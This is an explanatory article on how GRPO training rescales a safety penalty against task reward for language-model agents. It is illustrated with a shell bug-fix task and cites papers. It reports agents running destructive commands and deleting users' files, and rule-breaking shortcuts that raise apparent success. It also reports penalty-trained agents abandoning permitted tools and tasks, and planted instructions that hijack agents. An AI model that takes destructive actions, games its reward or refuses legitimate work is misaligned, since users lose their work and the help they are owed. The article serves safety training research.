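# How safety penalties are weighed against task reward when language-model agents are trained with GRPO

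## Training an agent with a task reward and a safety penalty

A language-model agent is a language model with access to tools. It writes a command, reads the output, and repeats until it declares the task finished or runs out of steps. Developers often improve such agents with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a scoring procedure grades each attempt, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what scored well. If the grade depends only on finishing the task, an agent can score well for fixing a program even if it deletes someone's uncommitted work along the way. A common remedy is to subtract a penalty from the grade whenever an attempt contains an unsafe action. By setting the size of that penalty relative to the reward for success, the designer decides how much success is worth giving up to avoid one unsafe action.

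Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm for this kind of training, compares each attempt's grade with those of a small group of other attempts at the same task and rescales the differences. This also rescales the safety penalty, so the penalty applied in training can differ from the one the designer set.

### A repair job in a shell

Suppose an agent fixes a bug in a code repository by running shell commands. It reads and edits files, runs whatever tests it finds, and stops. A test hidden from the agent then determines whether the repair worked. Separately, a rule flags destructive commands, such as `rm -rf`, which deletes a directory and everything in it, or `git reset --hard`, which discards uncommitted changes. *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) illustrates its training method with nearly the same case: several attempts at one bug fix, a hidden test, and a deduction for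 destructive commands or for editing the test files.

Coding agents commit this violation in practice. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) lists both commands among the operations that a simple request like "clean the folder" can hide. OpenAI had observed that its coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they found edits the user had made in the meantime. It therefore trained GPT-5.3-Codex with a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and rewarded the agent for not reverting them. In July 2026 OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux explained a handful of cases in which a later model, GPT-5.6, had deleted users' files (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026). Most commonly, the model was running with full access and no sandbox, tried to redefine the variable that points to the user's home directory, and deleted the directory by mistake. The Decoder noted that OpenAI's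 system card had documented a tendency to carry out destructive actions instead of asking the user.

The hidden test does not catch any of this, because it can pass even if the agent deleted an unrelated directory. A small model that Li and Shi trained on task outcomes alone still averaged 3.7 violations per attempt on TerminalBench, a benchmark of shell tasks. They argue that breaking rules can even help an agent, since shortcuts often raise the apparent success rate.

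Each attempt therefore gets two scores. The task reward R is 1 if the hidden test passes and 0 if it fails. The safety cost C is 1 if the rule flags at least one command and 0 otherwise.

### How a score changes the model

A *rollout* is one complete attempt by the agent at a task, including all its tool calls. The model writes its side of the rollout one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to each possible next token. The probability of its whole side is the product of the probabilities of the tokens it wrote. The shell's replies also affect the rollout's probability, but they do not depend on the model's parameters, so they drop out of the calculation of how to change those parameters. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) gives the full derivation.

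In reinforcement learning the model in training goes by the name of *policy*, and methods that adjust its parameters θ directly are policy-gradient methods. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes the core of all of them as one line:

Δθ ∝ Ψ · ∇ log π(action | situation)

The factor ∇ log π gives the direction in which to move the parameters to make the action more probable, and Ψ is a number measuring how well things went. The update moves the parameters in that direction if Ψ is positive and in the opposite direction if Ψ is negative. Doubling Ψ doubles the size of the update.

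The obvious choice for Ψ is the raw reward, which gives updates that are correct on average but very noisy. Suppose the agent has one choice to make, patching a function or rewriting it, and currently does each half the time. Patching scores 11 and rewriting scores 10. Let a single parameter, the log-odds of patching, control the choice, so that ∇ log π equals +½ for patching and −½ for rewriting. When the agent patches, the update is 11 × ½ = +5.5. When it rewrites, the update is 10 × −½ = −5. The average update is +0.25, which correctly moves the agent slightly toward patching, but each individual update is at least twenty times that size and equally likely to go in either direction.

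Subtracting the average score, 10.5, from each score first gives an update of 0.5 × ½ = +0.25 for patching and −0.5 × −½ = +0.25 for rewriting. The average update is unchanged, and the noise is gone because both actions now produce the same update.

The number subtracted is a *baseline*. Any baseline that does not depend on the action leaves the average update unchanged. Wang and colleagues prove this by noting that the probabilities of all possible actions add up to 1, so the contributions from a constant baseline add up to the gradient of 1, which is zero. The score minus the baseline is the *advantage*, which measures how much better an action turned out than the model's average from the same position. It determines how strongly the update makes a rollout more or less likely.

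### GRPO step by step

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older standard algorithm, trains a second network, the value model, to predict the average reward at every token. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning in language models, introduced GRPO to avoid the need for a value model, which is typically about as large as the policy and adds a heavy memory and computing burden. The value model is also hard to train well, because it has to be accurate at every token but the reward usually arrives only at the last one. GRPO instead runs the same task several times and takes the average reward.

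For one task, the procedure goes as follows.

1. Sample a group of G rollouts from the current model.
2. Score each rollout, which gives a reward Rᵢ for rollout i.
3. Subtract the group's mean reward from each Rᵢ.
4. Divide each difference by the group's standard deviation, σ.
5. Take the result as the advantage of every token the model wrote in that rollout, and apply a clipped update.

Steps 3 and 4 make up the formula

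Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / σ, where σ = √( (1/G) · Σⱼ (Rⱼ − mean(R))² )

Take eight rollouts of the repair task, four of which pass the hidden test. The rewards are four 1s and four 0s, so the mean is 0.5. Every reward lies exactly 0.5 from the mean, so σ is 0.5 as well. Each successful rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1 and each failed one gets (0 − 0.5) / 0.5 = −1. (Some software divides by G − 1 instead of G inside the square root. Then σ is 0.535 and the advantages are ±0.94.)

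If only one of the eight attempts had passed, the mean would be 0.125 and σ would be 0.331. The success would get an advantage of +2.65 and each failure −0.38. Training therefore reinforces a rare success much more strongly than a common one. Lambert describes this as a bias toward tasks on which nearly all attempts agree, though it can be useful because a single solution to a hard problem provides a lot of information. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division by σ to avoid this bias.

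The group mean is not quite a standard baseline because it includes the reward of the rollout being evaluated, but this does only slight harm. A proper baseline would be the average reward of the other rollouts in the group. Lambert shows that, before the division by σ, multiplying a rollout's difference from the group mean by G/(G − 1) gives its difference from that average. In a group of eight, including the rollout's own reward therefore makes every difference one eighth smaller and leaves their proportions unchanged.

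Step 5 borrows its clipping from PPO. Let ρ be the probability of a token under the model as it now stands, divided by its probability under the model that generated the rollout. GRPO maximizes the average, over tokens and rollouts, of

min( ρ·A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A )

where clip holds ρ between the two limits and ε is a small number. With ε at 0.2, a token from a successful rollout stops receiving a push once its probability has risen by 20 percent, and a token from a failed rollout stops once its probability has fallen by 20 percent. If a token's probability has moved in the wrong direction, the push continues at full strength. The purpose is to stop one batch of rollouts from changing the model too far.

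Clipping matters only when a developer takes several update steps on the same batch. On the first step, the model has not yet changed, so ρ equals 1 for every token and the clipping limits have no effect. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 rollouts per question and a single update per batch. In that setting, apart from averaging over each rollout's length, the advantage alone determines whether the reward raises or lowers each token's probability and how strongly, so any distortion in the advantage directly affects the update.

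The original objective also has a term that penalizes the policy for drifting from a fixed reference copy of itself. PPO-style training usually adds this term to the reward, but GRPO adds it to the objective separately, so it is not used to calculate the mean or σ. Lambert notes that many developers of reasoning models now leave the term out.

In step 5, every token in a rollout receives the same advantage. If the agent reads six files, writes a correct patch and then runs `rm -rf` on the wrong directory, the reading, the patch and the deletion all become more likely or all become less likely. The model learns which action was at fault only through differences in reward across many rollouts. Li and Shi avoid this by applying the penalty only to the tokens of the offending command, unlike the plain design that follows.

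### Adding the penalty

In *DeepSeekMath*, one reward model gave each answer to a mathematics problem a single score. Dividing by the standard deviation works well in that case because it removes the units, so a developer with a single reward doesn't need to worry about its scale. If the hidden test gave 10 points instead of 1, the mean of the group with four successes would be 5, σ would be 5, and the advantages would again be +1 and −1.

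With two scores, scale is exactly what the developer wants to control. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, observe that GRPO has mostly served to optimize a single objective, typically accuracy, and that recent projects with several objectives have tended to add up the rewards and run GRPO on the total, often without examining whether the algorithm suits the purpose. For a task reward and a safety cost, the total is

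S = R − λC

The penalty weight λ multiplies the safety cost before the subtraction. In the repair task, S can take four values.

| Rollout | R | C | S | S when λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test passes, no destructive command | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Test passes, destructive command | 1 | 1 | 1 − λ | 0.5 |
| Test fails, no destructive command | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Test fails, destructive command | 0 | 1 | −λ | −0.5 |

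Rewarding each clean rollout with a bonus of λ has the same effect as penalizing each violation by λ. The bonus gives R + λ(1 − C), which is S plus a constant λ, and subtracting the group mean removes the constant. A reward for leaving the user's edits alone, like the one OpenAI described, would act like a penalty for reverting them if a developer added it to the task reward in this way.

Published agent training already combines task rewards with penalties. *Beyond Trajectory-Level Attribution* (2026) does this on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks that an agent carries out through text. Success earned 10 points, failure earned 0, and invalid actions incurred a penalty of 0.1, with eight rollouts per group. This penalty is for mistakes rather than dangerous actions, but the same arithmetic applies to a safety penalty. Dividing the rewards and penalty by 10 sets success at 1 and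 the penalty weight at 0.01, so one penalty nominally cancels a hundredth of the reward for success.

Whether it does so in training depends on the group. Write p for the success rate, the fraction of rollouts in the group that pass the test, and q for the violation rate, the fraction that contain a destructive command. The group mean of S is then p − λq. If four of the eight rollouts succeed, two violate, and λ is 0.5, the mean is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.375. The advantage becomes

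Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − λCᵢ − (p − λq)) / σ

where σ is now the standard deviation of S in the group. The designer picks λ once, before training starts. The divisor σ comes from the rollouts themselves, and it can differ from task to task and from one week of training to the next. In groups where every rollout fails, *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) found that the division can cancel the coefficient on a secondary reward altogether. What, then, does a given λ buy once GRPO has normalized S?

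## What a penalty weight is supposed to mean

In S = R − λC, one violation cancels λ units of task reward. This is the *nominal exchange rate*, which the designer sets before training. At λ = 0.5, two violations cancel the reward from one success. Over many rollouts of a task, the average score is p − λq, where p and q are now the long-run rates of success and violation. A shift in the agent's behaviour improves that average if the change in p is greater than λ times the change in q.

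People easily confuse the penalty weight λ with three quantities that it influences but does not determine: how strongly a single update penalizes a violation, how much safety counts relative to task reward over a whole batch, and how often the trained agent commits violations.

The effective penalty for a violation is the amount by which it lowers a rollout's advantage. In the earlier group of eight, four rollouts succeed, two violate and λ is 0.5. If one violation occurs in a success and the other in a failure, σ is 0.545. With the group's mean and σ held fixed, success adds 1/0.545 = 1.84 to a rollout's advantage and a violation subtracts 0.5/0.545 = 0.92. One success still offsets exactly two violations, because GRPO divides both by the same σ. But on a task with a different σ, the same violation would lower the advantage by a different amount.

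How much the task reward or the safety penalty contributes to a batch's update depends on how many groups contain rollouts that score differently on it. Suppose that in 90 of a batch's 100 groups, every rollout has the same task outcome, while all 100 groups contain some rollouts that commit a safety violation and some that don't. The task reward can then distinguish between rollouts in only 10 groups, and the penalty can do so in all 100. The penalty therefore contributes most of the update even at a modest λ, whether or not the algorithm divides by σ.

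λ alone does not determine the violation rate. If a clean method works as well as a violating one, any positive λ favours the clean method, and an agent that maximized S perfectly would never violate. If the only way to succeed involves a violation and success is then certain, violating still gives a net gain of 0.1 at λ = 0.9, and the same agent would violate every time.

### When a shortcut pays

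Suppose the repair agent has a careful method that succeeds in 30 percent of rollouts and never commits a violation. It also has a shortcut, wiping all uncommitted changes before starting, that succeeds in 90 percent of rollouts but commits a violation in every one. The careful method scores 0.3 on average and the shortcut scores 0.9 − λ. The shortcut therefore scores higher than the careful method at λ = 0.5, where it averages 0.4, but lower at λ = 1, where it averages −0.1. The break-even weight is 0.6, the gain in success rate divided by the increase in violation rate.

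With rewards of 0 and 1, a weight of at least 1 makes every trade of this kind a loss. A violating success scores 1 − λ, which is then no more than 0, and a clean failure scores 0. However much the shortcut helps, it cannot beat giving up. (There is one tie. At exactly λ = 1, a shortcut that lifts success from 0 to 100 percent breaks even.)

This guarantee covers only shortcuts that cause a violation every time. A cleanup script that also raised success from 0.3 to 0.9 but destroyed the user's work in one run out of ten would have an average score of 0.9 − 0.1λ. At λ = 1 it would score 0.8, well above the careful method's 0.3. The weight would have to exceed 6 for the script to score lower than the careful method. If the script destroyed the user's work in one run out of a thousand, the weight would have to exceed 600.

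### The case against a very large weight

One reason not to set λ to 1,000 is that an agent can always avoid violations by doing nothing. An agent that gives up on its first turn scores 0. An agent that tries honestly, succeeds 30 percent of the time and violates by accident 5 percent of the time scores 0.3 − 0.05λ on average, which is negative once λ passes 6. So any weight large enough to deter the one-in-ten script also means this honest agent would score higher by doing nothing. Li and Shi call this the inaction trap.

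Something similar happened when Yu (2026), in *Policy-Verified Self-Training*, trained an agent on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which planted instructions try to hijack an agent doing ordinary tasks. A rule-based checker marked forbidden tool calls, and training taught the agent to prefer its compliant successes to rollouts with a forbidden call. The share of rollouts with a violation fell from 37.2 to 10.3 percent, partly because the agent avoided some tools. It stopped creating calendar entries altogether. Both held-out travel tasks that involved writing data required one, so its success on those tasks fell from 64.3 percent to zero. In banking, permitted money transfers fell from 24.4 to 2.2 per 100 rollouts. Yu used direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of better and worse rollouts and has no λ, so these results don't show which weight is too large. They do show that an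 agent trained not to misuse a tool may stop using it.

A designer can also penalize refusal. *InvThink* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) trains language models with GRPO on a safety reward equal to 1 minus the highest risk score that a moderation system gives the answer. One variant subtracts 0.3 whenever the model refuses a prompt that a judge considers safe. Such a refusal earns 0.7 if it has no risk, so answering earns more whenever the answer's risk score is below 0.3. The paper compares training with and without this penalty, which tests whether to include one but doesn't show why it should be 0.3.

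A large weight also magnifies the detector's mistakes. If the detector wrongly flags 2 percent of clean rollouts, false alarms reduce an honest agent's average reward by 0.02 at λ = 1 and by 2 at λ = 100, which is twice the reward for a success. Yu's checker flagged 71 of 570 successful training rollouts, and in 26 of those 71 it had rejected the action the user requested. Yu recommends running the untrained agent's successful rollouts through the detector before training to look for legitimate actions that it rejects.

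Li and Shi compared an exact rule with a language-model critic as the source of the penalty on customer-service tasks. The critic caught every violation the rule caught, but about 6 percent of its flags were wrong. Agents trained with the critic ended at zero task success, against an average of 0.33 with the rule. Li and Shi blame the false alarms because a critic that stayed fixed during training failed in the same way. The evidence is weak, since the 0.33 average comes from three runs with a standard deviation of 0.47, which is what one complete success and two complete failures would give.

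The penalty also ignores severity, because C is either 0 or 1. Resetting a scratch branch gets the same penalty as deleting the user's home directory. A λ suited to the deletion makes the agent give up repairs to avoid harmless resets, while a λ suited to the reset penalizes the deletion too little. After one violation, further ones add no penalty. Yu writes the reward as u − λv, where u is task success and v is the number of forbidden calls, so each further violation adds to the penalty. But the formula still penalizes an unauthorized calendar entry as much as an unauthorized payment. Giving each kind of violation its own weight solves this, but the designer then has to justify each weight.

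In GRPO, λ also affects σ, so raising λ past a certain point mostly weakens the task reward's effect on the advantage. In the group of eight above, raising λ twentyfold, from 0.5 to 10, raises σ from 0.545 to 4.36. The amount a violation subtracts from the advantage grows only two and a half times, from 0.92 to 2.29, while the amount success adds shrinks from 1.84 to 0.23.

### Fixed weights in a sum

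Some designers fix a target violation rate and let training learn the weight λ. Most recent papers on agent safety set their numbers by hand, most simply in a sum with constant weights. Yu's u − λv has this form, but Yu never had to choose a value for λ because the training pairs depended only on whether v was zero. An online method such as GRPO would need one.

In *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026) summed several reward terms without setting an explicit penalty for a violation. They sampled four rollouts per task and had a language model compare each pair and choose the safer and more appropriate one. A win earned 1 point and a tie half a point, so a rollout could earn up to 3 points from comparisons. Correct formatting earned up to 2 more, and turns longer than 400 tokens lost points in proportion to the excess. These numbers imply a trade-off that few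 people would choose deliberately, since losing one safety comparison lowers the reward by as much as writing one 800-token turn.

Agarwal and colleagues chose pairwise comparison because a single score can fail to distinguish an agent that refuses at once from one that follows a planted instruction and stops late. When they replaced the comparisons with individual scores, one model's refusal rate on harmful tasks fell from 87 to 79 percent. That supports comparing rollouts, but it is little evidence for or against the 3-to-2 ratio between safety and formatting. The reward also did not by itself determine how cautious an agent became, since training with it lowered Phi-4's refusal rate on benign requests from 43 to 19 percent and raised Qwen3-4B-Thinking's from 13 to 23 percent.

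### Different rewards for different requests

A designer can also sort requests by type and define good behaviour for each. *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning* (Sha, Tian and colleagues, 2025) does this with rewards of 0 and 1 and no penalty weight. On a benign request, the agent earns 1 for making a valid tool call without asking for confirmation. On a malicious request, it earns 1 for refusing and calling no tool. On a sensitive request, it must ask the user first and then obey the answer. Formatting checks multiply the reward, so a malformed response earns nothing. Sha and colleagues added a classifier to recognize refusals after they found that a model could try to use a tool without following the official tool-call format.

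This design doesn't have to justify how it weighs success against harm, because no request carries both a reward for success and a penalty for harm. But it does not fit the repair job, where the request is benign and the violation lies in how the agent carries it out. A rule that rewards any valid tool call on a benign request would also reward `rm -rf`.

*RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) kept the sorting but scored every rollout on four dimensions, each from −1 to 1. Apart from fixed deductions for unfinished rollouts and missing reasoning, the reward is a weighted average of the four scores, with weights that depend on the type of request.

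| Dimension | Weight on benign requests | Weight on sensitive requests | Weight on harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-use safety | 0.5 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Argument safety | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Response safety | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Helpfulness | 3.0 | 2.5 | 0 |

On a sensitive request, complete failure in tool-use safety lowers the reward by the same amount as complete failure in helpfulness. On a benign request, it lowers the reward by a sixth as much. On a harmful request, the agent cannot earn any helpfulness reward.

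Loye and colleagues describe the weights as heuristic. They tested them by training three models twice, once with these weights and once with weights that a language model proposed for each task. The fixed weights gave safety scores 0.1 to 3.0 points higher, and utility differed by no more than a point. A range of weights evidently works, so the test does not establish these as the right ones. They also tried an adapted version of Sha and colleagues' 0/1 rewards. On Qwen3-8B, it cut the average risk score from 52.7 to 24.2 percent, while the four-part reward cut it to 15.9 percent. GLM-4.7-Flash scored zero on a test of ordinary tool use after training with the adapted rewards, and two more runs with different random seeds also failed.

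When requests are sorted by type, the exchange rate between safety and task reward depends partly on the training data. A GRPO group contains rollouts of a single request, so the algorithm never compares a good refusal with a good repair. The number of requests of each type therefore helps determine how strongly training favors each behavior. Loye and colleagues used 2,000 harmful, 235 sensitive and 118 benign requests, or about 17 harmful requests for every benign one.

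In *SafeSearch*, Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2025) trained agents to answer questions by searching the web, and their reward design shows how a weight can lose its effect in GRPO. On ordinary questions, a correct answer earned 1. On harmful prompts, a safe answer earned 1 to 4 points for helpfulness and an unsafe one earned a negative score. A small term, weighted at 0.01, rewarded safe search queries and penalized unsafe ones. They then multiplied the entire reward for harmful prompts by 0.5. In PPO, which they also used, this factor halves the influence of harmful prompts on training. In plain GRPO it cancels out, because it scales every reward in the group and the standard deviation σ they are divided by equally. The 0.01 weight still has an effect because it scales only one term of the reward.

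### Gates

A *gated reward* pays for success only if the rollout was safe. In its simplest form it is R(1 − C).

| Rollout | R − λC, λ = 0.5 | R − λC, λ = 1 | R(1 − C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, no violation | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Success, violation | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Failure, no violation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Failure, violation | −0.5 | −1 | 0 |

Multiplying out gives R − RC, which is a penalty of exactly 1 that applies only when the agent succeeds. A success with a violation therefore scores 0, the same as any failure, and the average score is the rate of successes without a violation, or clean successes. The shortcut that always violates earns 0, less than the careful method's 0.3. Doing nothing also earns 0, so any attempt with some chance of a clean success has a higher expected score, which avoids the inaction problem of a large λ. The one-in-ten script still scores higher than the careful method.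 If its accidents are unrelated to whether the repair works, its clean success rate is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

The gate does not discourage destructive commands in failed attempts. An agent that can no longer finish the repair loses no reward by deleting a directory, and on a task it never solves, this is true of every attempt.

Yu's experiments suggest how much this can matter. Fine-tuning the agent only on successes that passed the checker, which amounts to a gate, left 28.8 percent of rollouts in violation, compared with 30.8 percent after fine-tuning on all successes. The gate made little difference because most successes were clean anyway. The rate fell to 10.3 percent when Yu added violating rollouts as negative examples. In the banking tasks, about three quarters of the violating training rollouts had also failed, and a gate adds no penalty for violations in failed rollouts. GRPO would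 make better use of a gate than this filter does, because it discourages rollouts that score 0 when others in the group score 1. But it would still discourage a failure with a violation no more than a clean failure.

Published gates often withhold only part of the reward. (Liu and colleagues also make one reward conditional on another in *GDPO*.) In *SaFeR-ToolKit*, Xu, He and colleagues (2026) trained a model that answers questions about images and writes out its safety reasoning in steps. The reward gives a weight of 0.7 to the quality of the answer, 0.2 to the depth of the reasoning and 0.1 to format. If the answer's safety score, which runs from 0 to 1, falls below a threshold, the quality score drops to 0.2 times the safety score. The gate does not affect depth or format, so an unsafe answer can still earn 0.3 for those and up to 0.14 for quality, out of a maximum of 1. Xu and colleagues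 explain why safety should come first, but they do not derive the weights. They compute advantages by subtracting the group mean without dividing by σ, so these amounts enter the update without being rescaled.

*AUDITPLAN* (2026) describes a gate in which the model must first commit to a plan that identifies the threat in a prompt. A correct plan earns 2 points if the answer is safe and loses 2 if it is unsafe. A safe answer after a wrong plan loses 0.5, so that a model cannot do well by refusing everything without recognizing the danger. That purpose explains why there is a deduction, but not why it is 0.5. An unsafe answer after a wrong plan scores 0, so once the plan is wrong, this part of the reward favours the unsafe answer. A separately weighted safety term has to outweigh the difference.

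## Task difficulty and the price of a violation

Take two rollouts in one group with the same task outcome, one with a violation and one without. Their total scores, S = R − λC, differ by λ. GRPO divides by σ_S, the standard deviation of S in the group, so their advantages differ by

price of a violation = λ / σ_S

By the usual rule for the variance of a difference,

σ_S² = σ_R² + λ²σ_C² − 2λ·Cov(R, C)

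Because R and C are each 0 or 1, σ_R² equals p(1 − p) and σ_C² equals q(1 − q). Cov(R, C) is the fraction of rollouts that both succeed and violate, minus pq. It is positive if successful rollouts violate more often than failed ones, and negative if they violate less often.

Task difficulty affects the price of a violation through p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when half the rollouts succeed and 0.11 when one in eight or seven in eight do. When p(1 − p) is smaller, σ_S is smaller and the price is higher, so the same destructive command tends to be penalized more heavily on very hard and very easy tasks than on moderately difficult ones.

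Within a group, however, one violation still cancels λ units of success, because GRPO divides both by the same σ_S. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, write the update from a whole group in a form that makes this plain. With the weight on task reward set to 1, it is

update = (N_R − λN_C) / σ_S

where N_R is the update that the mean-centred task reward would produce alone and N_C is the same for the safety cost. For a single group, the divisor changes the length of the update and leaves its direction alone.

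Girgis and colleagues describe joint normalization as distorting the designer's weights. They calculate effective weights of λσ_C/σ_S for the penalty and σ_R/σ_S for the task reward, both of which vary from group to group. But these weights apply to standardized quantities, where one unit of cost is a standard deviation of C rather than one violation. Converted back to violations and successes, their ratio is λ again. The distortion appears when training adds up updates from many groups, each with its own effective penalty per violation. *When Should a VLM Look?* (2026) describes the same effect in a model that receives a fixed penalty for certain visual tool calls, where differences in outcome within a group suppress the penalty and identical outcomes amplify it.

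### One violation among four successes

Suppose four of eight repair attempts pass the hidden test, and one of those four ran a destructive command. At λ = 0.5 the scores are 1, 1, 1, 0.5, 0, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.4375. Here σ_R² is 0.25, σ_C² is 0.109 and the covariance is 0.0625, so

σ_S² = 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.109 − 2 × 0.5 × 0.0625 = 0.215

and σ_S is 0.46. The price of the violation is 0.5/0.46 = 1.08. Each clean success gets an advantage of +1.21, each failure gets −0.94, and the violating success gets (0.5 − 0.4375)/0.46 = +0.13. The update therefore still makes the rollout with the destructive command slightly more likely.

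If the agent had left out the command, that rollout would have received +1, like the other three successes. The price of the violation is the gap in advantage between the violating success and a clean success in the same group. The violation lowered the rollout's own advantage by 0.87, somewhat less than the price, because it also lowered the group mean and changed σ_S.

The price also depends on whether the violating rollout succeeded. If one of the failed attempts had run the command instead, the covariance would be −0.0625, σ_S would rise to 0.58, and the price would fall to 0.86, because a violation in a failed rollout spreads the scores out, whereas one in a successful rollout pulls them closer together.

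### The weight at which a violating success stops being reinforced

A violating success scores 1 − λ and the group mean is p − λq. Its advantage is therefore proportional to

(1 − λ) − (p − λq) = (1 − p) − λ(1 − q)

which reaches zero at

λ = (1 − p) / (1 − q)

The update reinforces the violating success when λ is below this break-even weight and suppresses it when λ is above. In the group above, the break-even weight is 0.5/0.875 = 0.57, so λ = 0.5 is slightly too low to suppress it. (The earlier break-even weight of 0.6 was instead the weight at which a shortcut scores as well as a careful method.)

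The break-even weight rises as the task gets harder. In the table, λ is 0.5 and each group has one violation, always in a successful rollout, while the number of successes varies.

| Successes out of eight | σ_S | Price of the violation | Advantage of the violating success | Break-even weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 3.02 | +2.65 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 1.44 | +0.90 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 0.46 | 1.08 | +0.13 | 0.57 |
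| 6 | 0.43 | 1.17 | −0.44 | 0.29 |
| 7 | 0.35 | 1.44 | −0.90 | 0.14 |

The price of a violation is 1.44 whether two or seven of the eight rollouts succeed, but training treats a violating success differently in the two cases. On a hard task, where only two succeed, the violating success scores much better than the usual failure, so training reinforces it despite the penalty. On an easy task, where seven succeed, it scores worse than the usual clean success, so training suppresses it. The same change can happen on a single task as the agent improves. With λ = 0.5 and one violation in eight rollouts, training suppresses violating successes only once the agent succeeds in more than 56 percent of rollouts.

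None of this depends on dividing by σ_S, which cannot change an advantage's sign. With mean-centring alone, as in Dr. GRPO, the violating success in the group above has an advantage of +0.0625 instead of +0.13, and that advantage reaches zero at the same λ.

Designers of length penalties have the opposite aim. They want a correct answer to keep a positive advantage even if it is too long, but the same arithmetic can make that advantage negative. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DRPO*, give an example with six answers to a mathematics question, three of them correct. A length penalty reduces the correct answers' rewards from 1 to 0.73, 0.6 and 0.2. The longest correct answer then falls below the group mean, and its advantage drops from +1 to −0.17. They add that RLOO, which subtracts the average of the other rollouts and does not divide by σ, has the same problem.

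When nearly every answer is correct, some correct answers must receive negative advantages, because the advantages in a group add up to zero. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) gives the example of 15 correct answers out of 16, and therefore sets its penalty so that a top-scoring answer of average length keeps an advantage of at least zero. A safety penalty is usually meant to give the violator a negative advantage, and on such an easy task a small penalty is enough. If 15 of 16 answers succeed and one of those 15 commits a violation, any λ above 0.067 makes that answer's advantage negative.

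A positive advantage for a violating success is less worrying than its sign suggests if the agent also has a clean way to succeed. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) restates the classical condition: subtracting the group mean leaves the direction of the expected update unchanged as long as each rollout's reward depends only on that rollout. S = R − λC meets this condition, so before the division by σ_S the expected update still improves p − λq. The positive sign only means that the violating success scored above the agent's current average. Clean successes get a larger advantage, +1.21 against +0.13. As they become more common, the average rises and the violating success falls below it.

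The same argument weakens Li and colleagues' claim that the negative sign causes models to lose accuracy under length penalties. A penalty that is too large could also reduce accuracy. Their method keeps correct answers positive and performs better, but it also replaces GRPO's objective, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the sign.

### When the penalty swamps the task reward

Raising λ well above the break-even weight creates the opposite problem. At λ = 10, the same group of eight has scores of 1, 1, 1, −9, 0, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of −0.75 and a σ_S of 3.15.

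| Rollout | Advantage at λ = 0 | Advantage at λ = 0.5 | Advantage at λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean success | +1 | +1.21 | +0.56 |
| Violating success | +1 | +0.13 | −2.62 |
| Clean failure | −1 | −0.94 | +0.24 |

The penalty shrinks the gap between a clean success and a failure from 2 to 0.32. The update provides little signal about which repairs work, and it makes failed attempts more likely.

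As λ rises, the advantage of a failed attempt with no violation changes from negative to positive because GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward. Such an attempt scores 0, which is above the group mean of p − λq when λ exceeds p/q, or 4 in this group. The inaction trap described in the previous section begins at the same ratio.

The gap, by contrast, shrinks because of σ_S. Mean-centring alone would keep the gap at 1 for any λ, but the violator's advantage would then be −8.25, and a single rollout could dominate the batch. Dividing by σ_S avoids such a large update by scaling down both the task reward and the penalty. Girgis and colleagues attribute this joint scaling to the shared denominator.

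Raising λ increases the price of a violation only up to a point. In this group the price peaks at 3.27 when λ is 4, falls to 3.17 when λ is 10, and approaches 1/σ_C = 3.02 as λ grows further.

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, derive a general version of this effect. For a sum of rewards, the correlation between one reward and the advantage is

(σ_i² + the reward's covariances with the others) / (σ·σ_i)

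where σ_i is the standard deviation of that reward and σ that of the sum. A reward with a large spread therefore tends to control the advantage. In the repair group, the correlation between task reward and advantage is 0.94 at λ = 0.5 and −0.24 at λ = 10. It turns negative because the only violator was a success, so its penalty pulls the average advantage of successful rollouts below that of failed ones.

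Their experiments show how strongly one reward can dominate another, although they involve quality scores and not violations. They trained Llama-3.2-3B with GRPO to translate English into Japanese, using the sum of an accuracy score and a readability score as the reward. Readability rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60, and the model eventually stopped using Japanese characters because simple English earned a high readability score. In a simpler test with three rewards of very different variance, both GRPO and Dr. GRPO learned the low-variance rewards slowly or not at all. Dr. GRPO removes the division by σ, but this does not help a reward that another term outweighs in the sum itself.

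### When only violators succeed

Suppose the hidden test passes if the agent wipes all uncommitted changes before starting, and never passes otherwise. Every success is then a violation and every violation a success, so R = C and

S = (1 − λ)R

The standard deviation shrinks by the same factor, to |1 − λ|·σ_R. Dividing the reward's deviation from the group mean by this standard deviation cancels the size of 1 − λ and leaves only its sign. The advantage is therefore (R − p)/σ_R if λ < 1 and −(R − p)/σ_R if λ > 1. With four violating successes in a group of eight, the result is as follows.

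| λ | Score of a violating success | Its advantage, joint normalization | Its advantage, mean-centring only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | +1 | +0.25 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | +1 | +0.005 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.01 | −0.01 | −1 | −0.005 |
| 2 | −1 | −1 | −0.5 |

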